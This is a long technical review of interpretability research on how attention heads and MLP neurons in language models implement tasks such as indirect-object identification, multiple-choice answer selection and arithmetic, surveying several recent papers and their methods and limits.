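The total score for "Sue" is 9.4. Suppose the only competitor is the first "Mary", which has the same aunt-or-uncle feature but not the "token after 'Mary'" feature, so it scores 3.4. If these are the final scores, softmax gives "Sue" 99.8% of the attention. Removing the aunt-or-uncle feature at "Sue" lowers its score to 6 and its share to 93%. Removing the "token after 'Mary'" feature instead leaves the two positions tied at 50%.

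In the real model, Kamath and colleagues also found that two pairs had strong effects and the mixed pairs had only weak ones. The "Mary" pair is standard induction, while the aunt-or-uncle pair is a separate rule that favours the same token. They call this description a dramatic oversimplification, because other pairs also contribute, for example through a general preference for names.

Researchers tested the aunt-or-uncle rule on a similar prompt about an Aunt Sally. When they removed the feature from "Sally" only in certain heads' attention calculations, the model began to predict other aunts' names. This required altering between 3% and 10% of the model's heads, probably because later heads compensated. When they held the attention of all other heads fixed, they needed to alter fewer than half as many.

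In another case, several heads help a model answer yes or no when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow. Kamath and colleagues found that some heads, which they call concordance heads, attend from the colour to "banana" when the two fit, and discordance heads do so when they don't. They had expected the model to work out the colour of a banana and then compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this. The pair "yellow" and "banana" raises the attention score in concordance heads and lowers it in discordance heads, while "red" and "banana" does the reverse.

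When Kamath and colleagues weakened "yellow" and added "red" in the queries of the concordance heads, the model's answer changed from yes to no. Scaling the output of just one head could also change the answer. The same heads seem to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23. The researchers suggest that each head may check a different aspect of a statement, but they haven't confirmed this.

The method explains a score, but the attention weight also depends on the scores at every other position. The researchers can inspect those scores, but they have no automatic way to find which competing positions matter. The reconstruction error also has no nameable meaning, and it sometimes hides the step of interest. The roles they give to heads apply only to the prompt studied, and they expect the same heads to do other things on other prompts.

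### What HeadVis shows across a whole dataset

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents an interactive tool for studying an attention head across a large collection of texts. The tool shows where the head attends most strongly, breaks individual attention scores down into feature pairs, and groups similar queries, keys and outputs. The paper describes four heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku, explaining each with less certainty than the one before.

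The clearest example is an induction head that works on rhyme. In a poem, it attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream" and copies the line break, as an ordinary induction head would. It attends there because a feature for the vowel sound at the end of the current line matches a feature for a line break after that sound.

Researchers already knew that the next head helps measure the width of a line of text by attending from one line break to the previous one. HeadVis showed that it also connects the pieces of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability", and the pieces of years, such as "1" and "776". These three jobs accounted for most of the examples the researchers saw, and the head's queries, keys and outputs form separate clusters for them.

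Knowing that the head had a particular behaviour was not enough to predict when it would occur. The feature pairs for individual years suggested a rule covering 1000 to 1999, but when the researchers tried every year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for the years 1000 to 1986.

The third head was known for selecting answers to multiple-choice questions, but none of its strongest examples in ordinary text involved such questions. It seems to attend to content that earlier layers have marked as relevant and copy it, for instance in a dialogue between two speakers. Different texts involve entirely different features, yet the head's key matrix maps many of them close together. Luger and colleagues guess that the head does one general job across these texts. They can't test this properly because they don't have a description precise enough for particular examples to disprove.

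The last head attends to things that don't belong. The researchers wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as being in one country, though one was in another. In 98% of cases, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four. The pattern was much harder to see in ordinary text. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, for example, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a" with a weight of 0.87. An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to that "a" from the name of a Zambian charity, which no one could have known from the tokens alone. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08.

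Luger and colleagues suspect that attention superposition exists, but they have "no confirmed example in a real LLM". They do not present any of the four heads as a case of it, though they have not determined whether it plays a part in the second or third. They would accept a behaviour as an example if it were hard to interpret in any single head but became clear when several were viewed together. Some of them also worked on the April 2025 report, where comparisons suggested that features are spread over heads but did not reveal such a case.

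A head can also do several jobs without any superposition. A neuron always writes in the same direction, so if it responds to two unrelated things, later layers need other neurons to distinguish them. A head can write in many directions, so later layers may be able to identify which job it did from its output alone.

### Tracing signals through subspaces

Sparse autoencoders are not the only way to split an attention score. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, use the head's own weights. Singular value decomposition breaks *W_QK* into pairs of directions, *u_k* for the query and *v_k* for the key, each with a strength *σ_k*. The score becomes

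$$s_{ij}=\sum_k\sigma_k\,(x_i\cdot u_k)(v_k\cdot x_j)$$

The residual stream is the sum of earlier components' outputs, so each term splits again into contributions from those components. Franco and colleagues call a component's contribution along one of these directions a signal. Their method, ACC++, removes the most influential signals one at a time until the head's attention to the chosen token falls below a threshold. It recalculates the softmax after each removal to account for competing tokens. It then repeats this for the heads that wrote the signals, working backwards through the model.

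The resulting circuits are small. On the indirect-object task, circuits in GPT-2 Small averaged 154 connections, compared with 639 under an earlier version of the method. In Gemma 2 2B, a larger model, the number fell from 7,086 to 215. Most signals used only one direction.

For each signal, the researchers gave a language model texts where the signal was strong and asked it to describe the signal. They then checked whether the description picked out such texts more often than random ones. The descriptions passed this test for 63% of signals in GPT-2 Small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma, the largest of the three models. The test is lenient, since a description only has to do reliably better than chance.

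The signals also show differences that a head's name doesn't capture. Head 9.9 in GPT-2 Small is correctly called a name mover whether the right name comes first or second, but it finds the name differently in each case. When the right name comes second, as "Kelly" does in "Jack and Kelly", four earlier heads mark it as the second item in a pair, and 9.9 uses this mark to find it. When the right name comes first, 9.9 relies on vaguer signals about repeated or parallel structure. This fits Kissane and colleagues' finding that the model records whether a name came before or after "and".

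### Whether the head is the right unit

These results suggest that heads may be hard to explain because researchers have been trying to describe the wrong thing. The model's designers divide attention into heads, and nothing in training requires a behaviour to fit inside one. Features or subspaces might have simpler descriptions.

Good evidence supports part of this reply. Kamath and colleagues identified the feature pairs that directed attention to "Sue" and "banana", and changing those features changed the model's answers. In the 18-layer model, features that could use several heads were more accurate and easier to interpret than features tied to one. Still, the units a model is built from are sometimes a reasonable choice. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with MLP neurons as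 with autoencoder features.

It is also unclear what the right unit for attention would look like. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) replaces an attention layer with a much larger set of heads, each of which writes in a single direction. Only a few of them are active at each token. Luger and colleagues object that this splits copying into many features, one for each kind of content, when copying may be a single behaviour. They suspect that some behaviours need many directions even when isolated perfectly, and researchers have little experience interpreting behaviours of that kind.

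One main drawback of smaller units is reconstruction error. Kamath and colleagues placed an autoencoder at every layer because the alternatives they tried built up more error. The tradeoff was that their account of the MLP layers might apply only to the prompt they were studying. ACC++ avoids reconstruction error by working on the original model, but it doesn't explain why an MLP sends a particular signal.

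The other drawback is that both methods explain only one prompt at a time. A rule inferred from single prompts can be far from the head's actual behaviour, as the head that stops at 1986 shows. Reading a general rule from the weights is also difficult. According to a 2026 post in the Transformer Circuits Thread, even with a perfect set of features, the weights can strongly connect two features that never interact in real text, so the connection looks meaningful but does nothing useful.

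Features and subspaces are therefore better than whole heads for explaining why a head attended to a particular word in a particular text. Researchers have not yet shown that features and subspaces can fully explain what a head does across all texts.

### Training models with sparse weights

Researchers can train a model to be less tangled from the start, rather than untangle a finished one. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron or channel (one entry in a head's query, key or value vector) could then connect to only a few others, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept across many of them.

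The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they replaced the rest of the model's activations with their averages. These circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit severely harmed performance on the task.

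The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. An early MLP layer produces one signal that marks any opening quotation mark and another that is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A head in layer 10 uses the first signal as its key and the second as its value. Because its query is constant, the head always attends to the opening mark, and it copies that mark's type to the end of the string.

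Another circuit determines whether the model closes one list or two. One of its heads averages a signal for open brackets over the whole text, and a later head applies a threshold to that average. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The full model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. An explanation that predicts a new error is more convincing than one that only recovers a high score on the original prompts.

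Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. The researchers explained three circuits by hand, which took about a day each, and they had chosen those circuits because they looked simple. In circuits for harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several units that also did other things. The researchers also made the heads unusually small, with vectors of length 16, because they had the impression that small heads were more likely to do only one job each.

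To apply the method to ordinary models, Gao and colleagues trained sparse models alongside them, with connections that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change to the ordinary model, that model became much more likely to choose the other mark. They describe this work as preliminary.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether single weights in such models make sense across all of a model's training text, not just on chosen tasks. They set one weight to zero, found where the predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. They counted a rule only if it also worked on new text. Rules passed this test for 15% of the nonzero weights sampled from Gao and colleagues'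 model and 9.6% in another sparse model, compared with 1.5% in an ordinary model with the same design as the second sparse model and 0.4% in Pythia-70M. The weights came from MLP layers, so the result is only indirect evidence about heads. A rule for when a weight matters also does not explain what the weight does.

Even a small, readable circuit may not be the one the model uses. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) reproduced the main results of Gao and colleagues but presented evidence that their circuits do not reflect the model's true computations. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that replacing activations with averages is an imperfect test. They write that full confidence would require some form of causal scrubbing, which Redwood Research used on induction heads.

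## Multiple-choice heads in a 70-billion-parameter model

Most of the detailed accounts come from small models. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried the same methods on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from 2022 that is about 600 times the size of GPT-2 Small. They studied how it gives the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice question. Chinchilla is now far behind the best models, and much smaller ones can do this task. The team located the heads that produce the letter but could only partly explain what those heads compute.

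### Knowing the answer and naming its letter

The questions came from MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a benchmark of about 16,000 questions on subjects from high-school biology to accounting. Each question has four options, labelled (A) to (D), and the prompt ends with "Answer: (", so the next token should be a letter. Suppose a question asks which planet is largest, with the options Mars, Jupiter, Venus and Earth. The model has to work out that the answer is Jupiter and then find its label, B. Lieberum and colleagues studied only the second step.

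The researchers first compared three sizes of Chinchilla, scoring each model on whether it chose the letter of the right answer and, separately, on whether it chose the text of that answer. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Parameters | Accuracy scored by letter | Accuracy scored by text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

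The 7-billion-parameter model had some of the knowledge but could not use it to choose the right letter. A second test required no knowledge, only picking the option that matched a given fragment of a word. Again, only the largest model did better than guessing. The smaller ones divided their probability evenly among A, B, C and D, so they had learned to answer with one of these letters but not how to pick the correct one.

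The researchers suspected that the task itself is not hard and that the smaller models lacked practice, because multiple-choice questions are rare in training data. Later results support this. Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) found in *Answer, Assemble, Ace* that Olmo, an open model with 7 billion parameters, went from near guessing to almost 100% accuracy at matching a colour to its letter between 80,000 and 100,000 steps into training. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) report in *MIB* that a version of Qwen 2.5 with only half a billion parameters got a perfect score on a similar task.

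### Picking 45 components out of 5,200

Chinchilla has 80 layers, each with 64 heads and an MLP, which makes 5,200 components. To find the ones that favour the right letter, Lieberum and colleagues calculated how much each component directly adds to the logits of the four letters, then subtracted the average of the four. If B is the right answer and ℓ stands for what the component adds to each letter, then

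$$\text{direct effect}=\ell_B-\frac{\ell_A+\ell_B+\ell_C+\ell_D}{4}$$

A component that adds 3 to B and 1 to each of the other letters has a direct effect of 1.5. One that adds 3 to all four has a direct effect of zero, although it may help the model answer with a letter instead of some other word. The researchers did not study that part of the behaviour.

Averaged over 128 questions, 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLPs) accounted for 80% of the total positive direct effect. That total excludes components whose direct effect on the correct letter is negative, so 80% is not a share of the net effect. When the team patched the outputs of all 45 from one question into the model's run on another, the model recovered most of its accuracy on the first question's answer. All the questions came from six subjects in which Chinchilla does particularly well.

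The researchers patched the 45 components one at a time to measure each one's total effect, which includes whatever later components do with its output. The total effects often differed from the direct effects. Head 18 in layer 24 (L24H18) had a small direct effect but a very large total effect, because later heads depend on it. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, which the researchers could not explain satisfactorily. They suggested that later layers may weaken logits that are too strong, or that mixing activations from two questions may disturb the model.

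More strangely, nearly all of the 45 had a negative total effect on questions where the answer was B, as if each made the correct answer less likely. Lieberum and colleagues suspected that self-repair was distorting the measurements but did not confirm this. The total effects also varied so much between questions that the team decided not to use them to shorten the list.

### From "Jupiter" to "B"

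The team sorted the 32 heads by where they attend from the end of the prompt. "Correct letter" heads attend to the label of the right answer and raise its logit. L40H62, which has the largest direct effect, is one of them. "Single letter" heads attend mostly to one fixed letter, whichever answer is right, and "uniform" heads attend to all four labels about equally. "Amplification" heads attend to the last few tokens and seem to strengthen information already there. Some heads fall between these groups.

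Most of the 13 MLPs also specialise in one or two letters. They contribute strongly when one of those letters is the right answer, and contribute little or even do harm when another is. None of these MLPs or single-letter heads could choose the right answer on its own. Several single-letter heads might manage it together, which would be a case of attention superposition, but the researchers did not test this. So part of the model's accuracy across questions comes from components that follow no general rule.

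The correct-letter heads look more like a general method, but they can't get the answer from the label they attend to. In "(B) Jupiter", the label comes before the text, so the vector at "B" contains nothing about Jupiter. To find the source of the heads' information, the researchers altered only what each earlier component contributed to their queries. L24H18 had the strongest and most consistent influence. It attends from the end of the prompt to the last token of the right answer's text, here "Jupiter", and its output at the end of the prompt helps form the correct-letter heads' queries. Two other heads behave similarly, and the team called all three "content gatherers".

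Many MLPs, mostly after layer 15, strengthen the information at each label about which letter it is. The correct-letter heads use this information as their values, and different heads depend on different MLPs. The content gatherers determine which label gets attention, and the MLPs supply what the correct-letter heads copy from it. Lieberum and colleagues did not find out how L24H18 identifies "Jupiter" as the right answer, but they guessed that its query contains a compressed form of the question.

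### Compressing a head to three dimensions

The next step was to find out what the queries and keys of the correct-letter heads represent. The researchers collected them from 1,024 questions and split each into its average and the part that varies. The score for a label is then the sum of four terms:

$$q\cdot k=(\bar q+q')\cdot(\bar k+k')=\bar q\cdot\bar k+q'\cdot\bar k+\bar q\cdot k'+q'\cdot k'$$

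The bars mark the averages. The first two terms are the same for all four labels, so they can't affect which one the head attends to most. The third would matter if the query were the same for every question and matched whichever label is marked correct. In practice, only the last term distinguished the right label from the others. The query must therefore indicate a particular label, such as the second, and the key must indicate which label it belongs to.

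The team then applied singular value decomposition to the parts that vary. This finds the direction along which the vectors differ most, then the direction that accounts for most of the remaining difference, and so on. Keeping only the first few directions gives a compressed version of each vector. The first three captured roughly 65% to 80% of the variation in queries and keys, and a separate decomposition of the values captured 80% to 90%.

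Lieberum and colleagues replaced the full 128-dimensional vectors with these three-dimensional versions, and the heads' direct effects on the answer barely changed. Patching in attention calculated from the compressed queries and keys worked as well as patching in the full attention. In the three remaining dimensions, L40H62's keys form four tight clusters, one for each letter, at the corners of a tetrahedron. Each query points towards the cluster for the right answer, though the queries are more scattered than the keys, perhaps because the model is sometimes uncertain.

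Four points always fit in a three-dimensional space, so the number three is unsurprising in itself. It is more informative that the heads did not need the variation that the compression discarded. The tetrahedron shows only that the head keeps four labels apart, not which property it uses to do so, since the label after "(A) Mars" is both the second item in the list and the letter B.

### What happens with random letters

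The researchers guessed that the three dimensions represent "Nth item in a list". If so, the compressed heads should still work when the second item has a different label. They tested this by changing the prompts.

Some changes to the prompt, such as removing the introductory sentence or separating the options with semicolons instead of line breaks, made no significant difference. Position in the prompt was also unlikely to be the explanation, because patching worked between questions of different lengths, where the same label falls in different places. But when the team replaced A, B, C and D with random capital letters such as O, E, B and P, the compressed attention recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With the labels 1 to 4, Chinchilla itself did poorly, and the correct-letter heads did not seem to contribute at all.

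The result with random capitals is better than it would be if the heads only recognised the letters A to D, but worse than if they only counted items. Lieberum and colleagues concluded that the heads use both kinds of information. With new labels, the keys and queries of L40H62 pointed in roughly the same directions as before but were shorter in the directions that matter.

Shorter query and key vectors weaken the head by narrowing the gaps between attention scores. Suppose the head attends only to labels, and the right label scores 4 more than each of the other three. Softmax then gives the right label 95% of the attention. If the query and the keys both shrink to half their length, the lead falls to a quarter, from 4 to 1, and the right label gets only 48%. That is still more than any other label gets, but more than half of what the head copies now comes from wrong labels.

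The team tried to write the head's operation as a short computer program. The program gives each label an item number, finds the label with the correct number, and raises that letter's logit. The researchers consider this accurate only to a first approximation, because the program doesn't predict that the head will weaken when the labels are O, E, B and P. They expected such details to matter even more for a list labelled 1, 2, C, D.

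The methods that found the 45 components could not settle this, because an "Nth item" head and a "letter B" head get the same scores as long as the second option is always B. Nanda, who took part in the study, wrote that nothing fundamental about the standard methods broke at this scale, though they took many months of manual work. He described the attempt to say what the heads represented as "pretty messy" and guessed that it would be messy in models of any size.

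A discussion under Nanda's post offers a possible reason for this mixture. If the second option in the training data is nearly always labelled B, a model gains nothing by separating position from letter and can use both. It could also use a third property, such as the number of wrong answers that came before.

Lieberum and colleagues did not study the heads on ordinary text. The heads might do something else there, as the answer-selecting head that Luger and colleagues examined in Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to do.

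### Position first, letter later

Several later studies of open models have separated the order of the options from their labels. Mueller and colleagues tested the hypothesis that a model first works out the position of the right answer and then looks up the letter there. Suppose the right answer is second in a list labelled A to D, and in another prompt the right answer is third and labelled T. If researchers copy only the position information from the other prompt, the model should answer C, the third letter in its own list. If they copy the letter information, it should answer T.

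The researchers trained a search to find the directions in the residual stream that carry each kind of information. On school science questions, copying the position produced the expected letter 88% of the time in Gemma 2 2B and 84% in Llama 3.1 8B, using the best layer in each. This is good evidence that position and letter are partly separate in these models, but weaker evidence that the models normally use the directions this way, because, as Lieberum and colleagues point out, a search trained to make a hypothesis succeed can overfit to it.

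Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, tested when the position and the letter of the right answer appear in a model's processing. They trained simple classifiers to read the right answer from the residual stream of Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B, then shuffled the labels. At the line break after the last option, the classifiers could still identify the right answer's position in the middle layers, but not its new letter. At the end of the prompt, in layers close to the output, they could identify the letter but no longer the position.

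But when Wong and colleagues patched the directions their classifiers used, the answer changed if they patched at the final "(" and hardly changed if they patched at the earlier line break. So the position is already present at the line break, but the experiment doesn't show that the model uses it in that form. Shuffling the labels greatly changed how Qwen represented them, whereas Llama's representations depended more on the order of the list. The mixing of position and letter seen in Chinchilla may therefore be stronger in some models than in others.

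Wiegreffe and colleagues had seen signs of the same two steps in Olmo. Patching between prompts with different right answers pointed to layer 24, where a single head accounted for most of the effect. When the right answer stayed in the same position but its label changed from a letter to a number, the important layer was 29. They suggest that layer 24 handles the position and layer 29 handles the label.

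With random labels such as Q, Z, R and X, Olmo's middle layers favoured A, B, C and D, even though none of these were in the prompt, and the model switched to the right label only at layer 29. Qwen 2.5 1.5B made a similar switch at layer 23. If Chinchilla does the same, that could explain why its correct-letter heads work less well with random letters, but nobody has tested this. Some of Olmo's heads favour particular letters, as in Chinchilla, but its MLPs raise the scores of all four letters together, while most of the MLPs in the Chinchilla study favour one or two.

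The choice of labels also affects heads in a model that takes images. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) identifies four "copy" heads in Qwen2.5-VL that stay among the ten most selective for every set of labels tested, though the strength of their preference for one option varies between sets. *Listening to the Wise Few* (2024) defines a similar class of "select-and-copy" heads, which choose a label by the meaning of its option rather than its position in the list.

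### How a head finds the right option

The least explained part of the Chinchilla account was how a head such as L24H18 finds the text of the right answer. Sun, Kong and colleagues (*How LLMs Are Persuaded*, 2026) studied heads that attend to similar places in four families of open models. They took questions the models answered correctly and added a passage arguing for a wrong option, which often changed the answer. Then they restored one component at a time to the state it had without the passage.

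In each model, only one or a few heads had a large effect. In Llama 3 8B, restoring the output of head L17H24 raised the probability of the right answer by 47 percentage points on average. Restoring only where the head attends, without changing the values it reads, raised that probability by 42 points. The passage therefore works mainly by shifting the head's attention to the wrong option, which the head then copies.

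These "decision heads" attend to the line break at the end of an option rather than to its label, so Sun and colleagues compare them to Chinchilla's content gatherers. They found that a single direction in the keys largely determines which option gets the most attention. Adding this direction to an option's key made the model select that option more often. They also traced changes along this direction to earlier heads that attend to keywords in the persuasive passage. The same decision heads help models change their answers when new evidence justifies it, as well as when a text misleads them.

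Anthropic described a similar arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku in November 2025. The heads attend to the right answer when "correct answer" features in the keys match query features for needing a multiple-choice answer. A second interaction in the same heads can draw attention away from the right answer when the user seems to have a harmful purpose, so no single rule determines where the heads attend.

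In both of these cases, the key marks the best option and the query is much the same for every question. Lieberum and colleagues looked for this pattern in the correct-letter heads and did not find it. The two results can both be true if the heads work in sequence, with one head finding the option that earlier layers have marked as best and a later head using the result to pick out a label.

The decision heads don't show what the position code in Chinchilla represents. Their outputs also form a tetrahedron with one corner for each option, but Sun and colleagues used the labels A to D in their main tests, so the second option was again labelled B.

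Researchers can also still find a head that matters a great deal without learning what it does. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing head L0H14 from Llama 3.2 3B lowers its MMLU score from 60.4% to 23.7%, slightly worse than guessing, but its score on mathematical word problems by only 1.3 points. Removing L0H16, another head in the same layer, does almost as much damage. Both are in the model's first layer, where each vector contains little more than the token itself, so neither head has enough information to identify the right answer. They presumably prepare something that later heads need, but the scores don't show what it is.

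## Addition: many partial rules or one algorithm

Given "226 - 68 =", Meta's Llama 3 8B outputs "158" as its next token in a single pass through its layers, without writing out any steps. Researchers disagree about how it does this. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues argue in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that such models combine many partial rules rather than follow a single procedure. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) argue in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that models represent numbers as positions on dials and add them by turning the dials.

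Both studies concern only answers that a model gives in one step. Models can solve far harder problems when they write out their working or run a program, so neither study shows the limit of what current models can do in mathematics.

In both accounts, attention heads mostly carry the numbers to the end of the prompt, and MLP neurons do most of the arithmetic. The heads are therefore fairly easy to describe. The accounts differ on what the neurons do with the numbers.

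### From the two numbers to the equals sign

Llama 3 8B has a single token for every whole number up to 999, so "226 - 68 =" is four tokens long. Nikankin and colleagues used prompts of this form with all four basic operations and numbers up to 300. To find the components that matter, they replaced one activation at a time with the corresponding activation from another prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how far the probability of 158 fell and that of 38 rose.

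Few heads had much effect. Addition, subtraction and division each needed six, while multiplication needed 20. Three of the heads serve all four operations, attending from the equals sign to the first number (L16H21), the second number (L15H13) and the operator (L2H2). The circuit worked as well as before when earlier heads were blocked from moving information into the positions these three attend to. What L16H21 copies from "226" therefore contains nothing about the second number, 68.

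The first MLP adds useful facts about each number before the heads copy it. One of its neurons is active for numbers near 17 or 170, another for numbers above 100, and a third for numbers ending in 8.

The circuit kept these heads and all the MLPs intact and replaced every other head's output with its average. It recovered 96% of the model's performance, measured by the right answer's logit as a share of the highest logit, relative to a baseline that averaged every component. Because the circuit included every MLP, the score mainly shows how few heads the task needs.

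The researchers then looked inside the MLPs. A simple classifier could reliably read the answer from the vector at the equals sign only from layer 16 onwards. In each of those layers, 200 neurons, about 1.5% of the total, were enough to keep performance high, which makes 3,200 neurons for each operation.

The important neurons vary between operations. Nikankin and colleagues report that about 45% of them are unique to each operator. To get this figure, they compared the sets for two operations and divided the number of neurons in both by the number in either, which gave 54% on average. If each set has 3,200 neurons, about 2,240 are in both, so roughly 30% of the neurons that matter for addition would be missing from the set for subtraction, not the 45% a reader might assume.

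### Partial rules that single out 158

Nikankin and colleagues plotted each important neuron's activity for every pair of numbers and used the logit lens to see which answers it promoted. Neuron 12439 in layer 24, for instance, is active on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of numbers in that range.

Other neurons respond to a remainder, such as results divisible by 8, or to a pattern of digits, such as a 6 in the tens place. Some respond when the two numbers are equal, and in subtraction these promote 0. A few division neurons promote a small set of unrelated results. Many neurons respond to only one of the two numbers, and their output often doesn't look like an answer but may be information that later neurons use.

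An invented example shows how such rules can produce 158. Suppose three rules apply to 226 − 68, and each adds 1 to the score of every answer it favours.

| Candidate | Result from 150 to 180 | Result ends in 8 | Result from 130 to 160 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 148 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 157 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 178 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Each rule favours more than one number, but 158 is the only number that all three favour. The numbers 158, 168 and 178 would tie without the last rule, and other rules would have to separate them.

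To label neurons at scale, the researchers compared the prompts that activated each neuron most with the prompts that a rule would predict. If at least 60% matched, they assigned the rule to the neuron. By this test, 91% of the 3,200 neurons followed at least one rule. The threshold is lenient, since up to 40% of a neuron's strongest prompts can fail to fit its rule. The researchers also tested each neuron against many ranges, remainders and digit patterns, which makes a chance match more likely.

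### Two ways of removing rules

Nikankin and colleagues ran two knock-out experiments to test whether the labels describe what the neurons do. In the first, they set all the neurons for one rule to zero and compared accuracy on 100 prompts to which the rule applied and 100 to which it didn't. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, on the prompts to which the rule applied, and by less on the others.

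A bag of heuristics should produce a partial loss of accuracy. But the researchers also found that some neurons stay inactive on prompts where their rule applies, so the remaining accuracy is due partly to overlapping rules and partly to inaccurate labels.

In the second experiment, the researchers used only a prompt's numbers and correct answer to work out which rules should apply, then removed the neurons that best matched those rules. In Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, accuracy fell much further than when they removed the same number of neurons with unrelated rules. This is better evidence than the labelling, because the researchers used the labels to predict which neurons a particular prompt would need.

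Mistakes could arise because too few rules apply to a prompt or because the rules that apply add too little to the right answer's logit. One comparison used 50 prompts that Llama 3 8B answered correctly and 50 that it got wrong. The prompts it got wrong had slightly more neurons with relevant rules, so a shortage of rules was not the cause. Those neurons added less in total to the right answer's logit, but the difference in contribution was small, and 50 prompts of each kind can't rule out other causes.

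### How the rules develop during training

Nikankin and colleagues found no sign that Pythia-6.9B first learned addition by another method and later replaced it with rules. They examined saved versions of the model from training step 23,000 to the final step, 143,000. The final rules appeared gradually. At each stage, neurons that kept the same rule until the end accounted for 79% of the rules' total contribution on average. Removing 25 relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero at every stage.

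However, even after training, Pythia gets only 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions right on these prompts, compared with 97% and 96% for Llama 3 8B. Its training history may therefore not apply to a model that calculates well.

The study has two broader limits, both acknowledged in the paper. People chose the types of rule, so the labels reflect patterns that people notice. All the numbers were single tokens, whereas the method taught in school works on separate digits. A model that receives "226" as "2", "2" and "6" might calculate differently.

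### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark started with how a model represents numbers rather than what its neurons do. They studied how GPT-J (an open model with 6 billion parameters), Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B add two numbers from 0 to 99.

As a number increases, some properties of its vector in GPT-J grow steadily and others repeat. Among the patterns that repeat quickly, those with periods of 2, 5 and 10 stood out. A period of 2 separates odd numbers from even ones, and a period of 10 tracks the last digit. The researchers added a period of 100, because that slower pattern was also strong and suits numbers written in base 10. They then approximated the vector for a number *a* as

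$$h(a)=C\left[a,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{2},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{2},\ \ldots,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{100},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{100}\right]^{\top}$$

The matrix *C* turns nine values into a full-length vector. These are the number itself and a cosine and a sine for each of the four periods. Each cosine and sine pair gives the position of a hand on a dial. On the dial with period 10, the hand points the same way for 8, 18 and 38. A point that circles while moving along a line traces a helix, like the wire of a spring, so the researchers call this shape a generalised helix.

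The wave patterns are also called Fourier features, after the mathematical method of writing a function as a sum of waves. Finding them is weak evidence about how a model adds. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found the same periods in every language model it examined, and even in a simple count of how often each number occurs in text. One older type of network had a stronger wave at period 10 than a transformer trained on the same text. A simple classifier could recover the last digit from the transformer's number vectors, but did no better than chance on the older network's. The paper proves that such a classifier needs a visible wave to work, but the wave doesn't guarantee that the information is in a usable form.

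Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore tested the helix by patching. They changed the first number in a sum, ran GPT-J on the changed sum, and replaced the vector at the changed number with an approximation of the vector for the original number. The table shows how much each approximation raised the logit of the original sum's answer, at the layer where it worked best.

| Vector copied into the sum | Rise in the answer's logit |
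|---|---|
| Actual vector | 8.34 |
| Helix with nine terms | 7.21 |
| Dials without the straight line | 6.83 |
| The nine directions in which the vectors vary most | 6.13 |
| Ninth-degree polynomial | 3.09 |

The helix had 86% of the effect of the real vector. A helix fitted to shuffled numbers didn't work, so the formula isn't flexible enough to fit just anything. Removing the helix's directions from the model did about as much damage as removing the whole vector. This is good evidence that GPT-J uses the helix when it adds.

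The helix did worse than the nine most variable directions in three other tasks: division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and solving *x* − *a* = 0. Number vectors must contain other structure that those tasks use.

### Adding by turning dials

The proposed method of addition is called the Clock algorithm. Researchers first described it in one-layer transformers trained only on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, so five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock.

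To add 27 to 38, the hand on the period-10 dial starts at 8 and turns 7 more steps to 15, which is the same position as 5. On the period-100 dial, the hand moves from 38 to 65. The period-2 dial gives an odd answer, and the period-5 dial gives a multiple of 5. All four positions fit 65. The procedure needs no separate carrying step because the largest dial turns by the full value of each number.

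If α and β are the angles for the two numbers on one dial, the new position follows from

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta)=\cos\alpha\cos\beta-\sin\alpha\sin\beta,\qquad \sin(\alpha+\beta)=\sin\alpha\cos\beta+\cos\alpha\sin\beta$$

A model that multiplies and adds the right parts of two helices could therefore build the helix for their sum.

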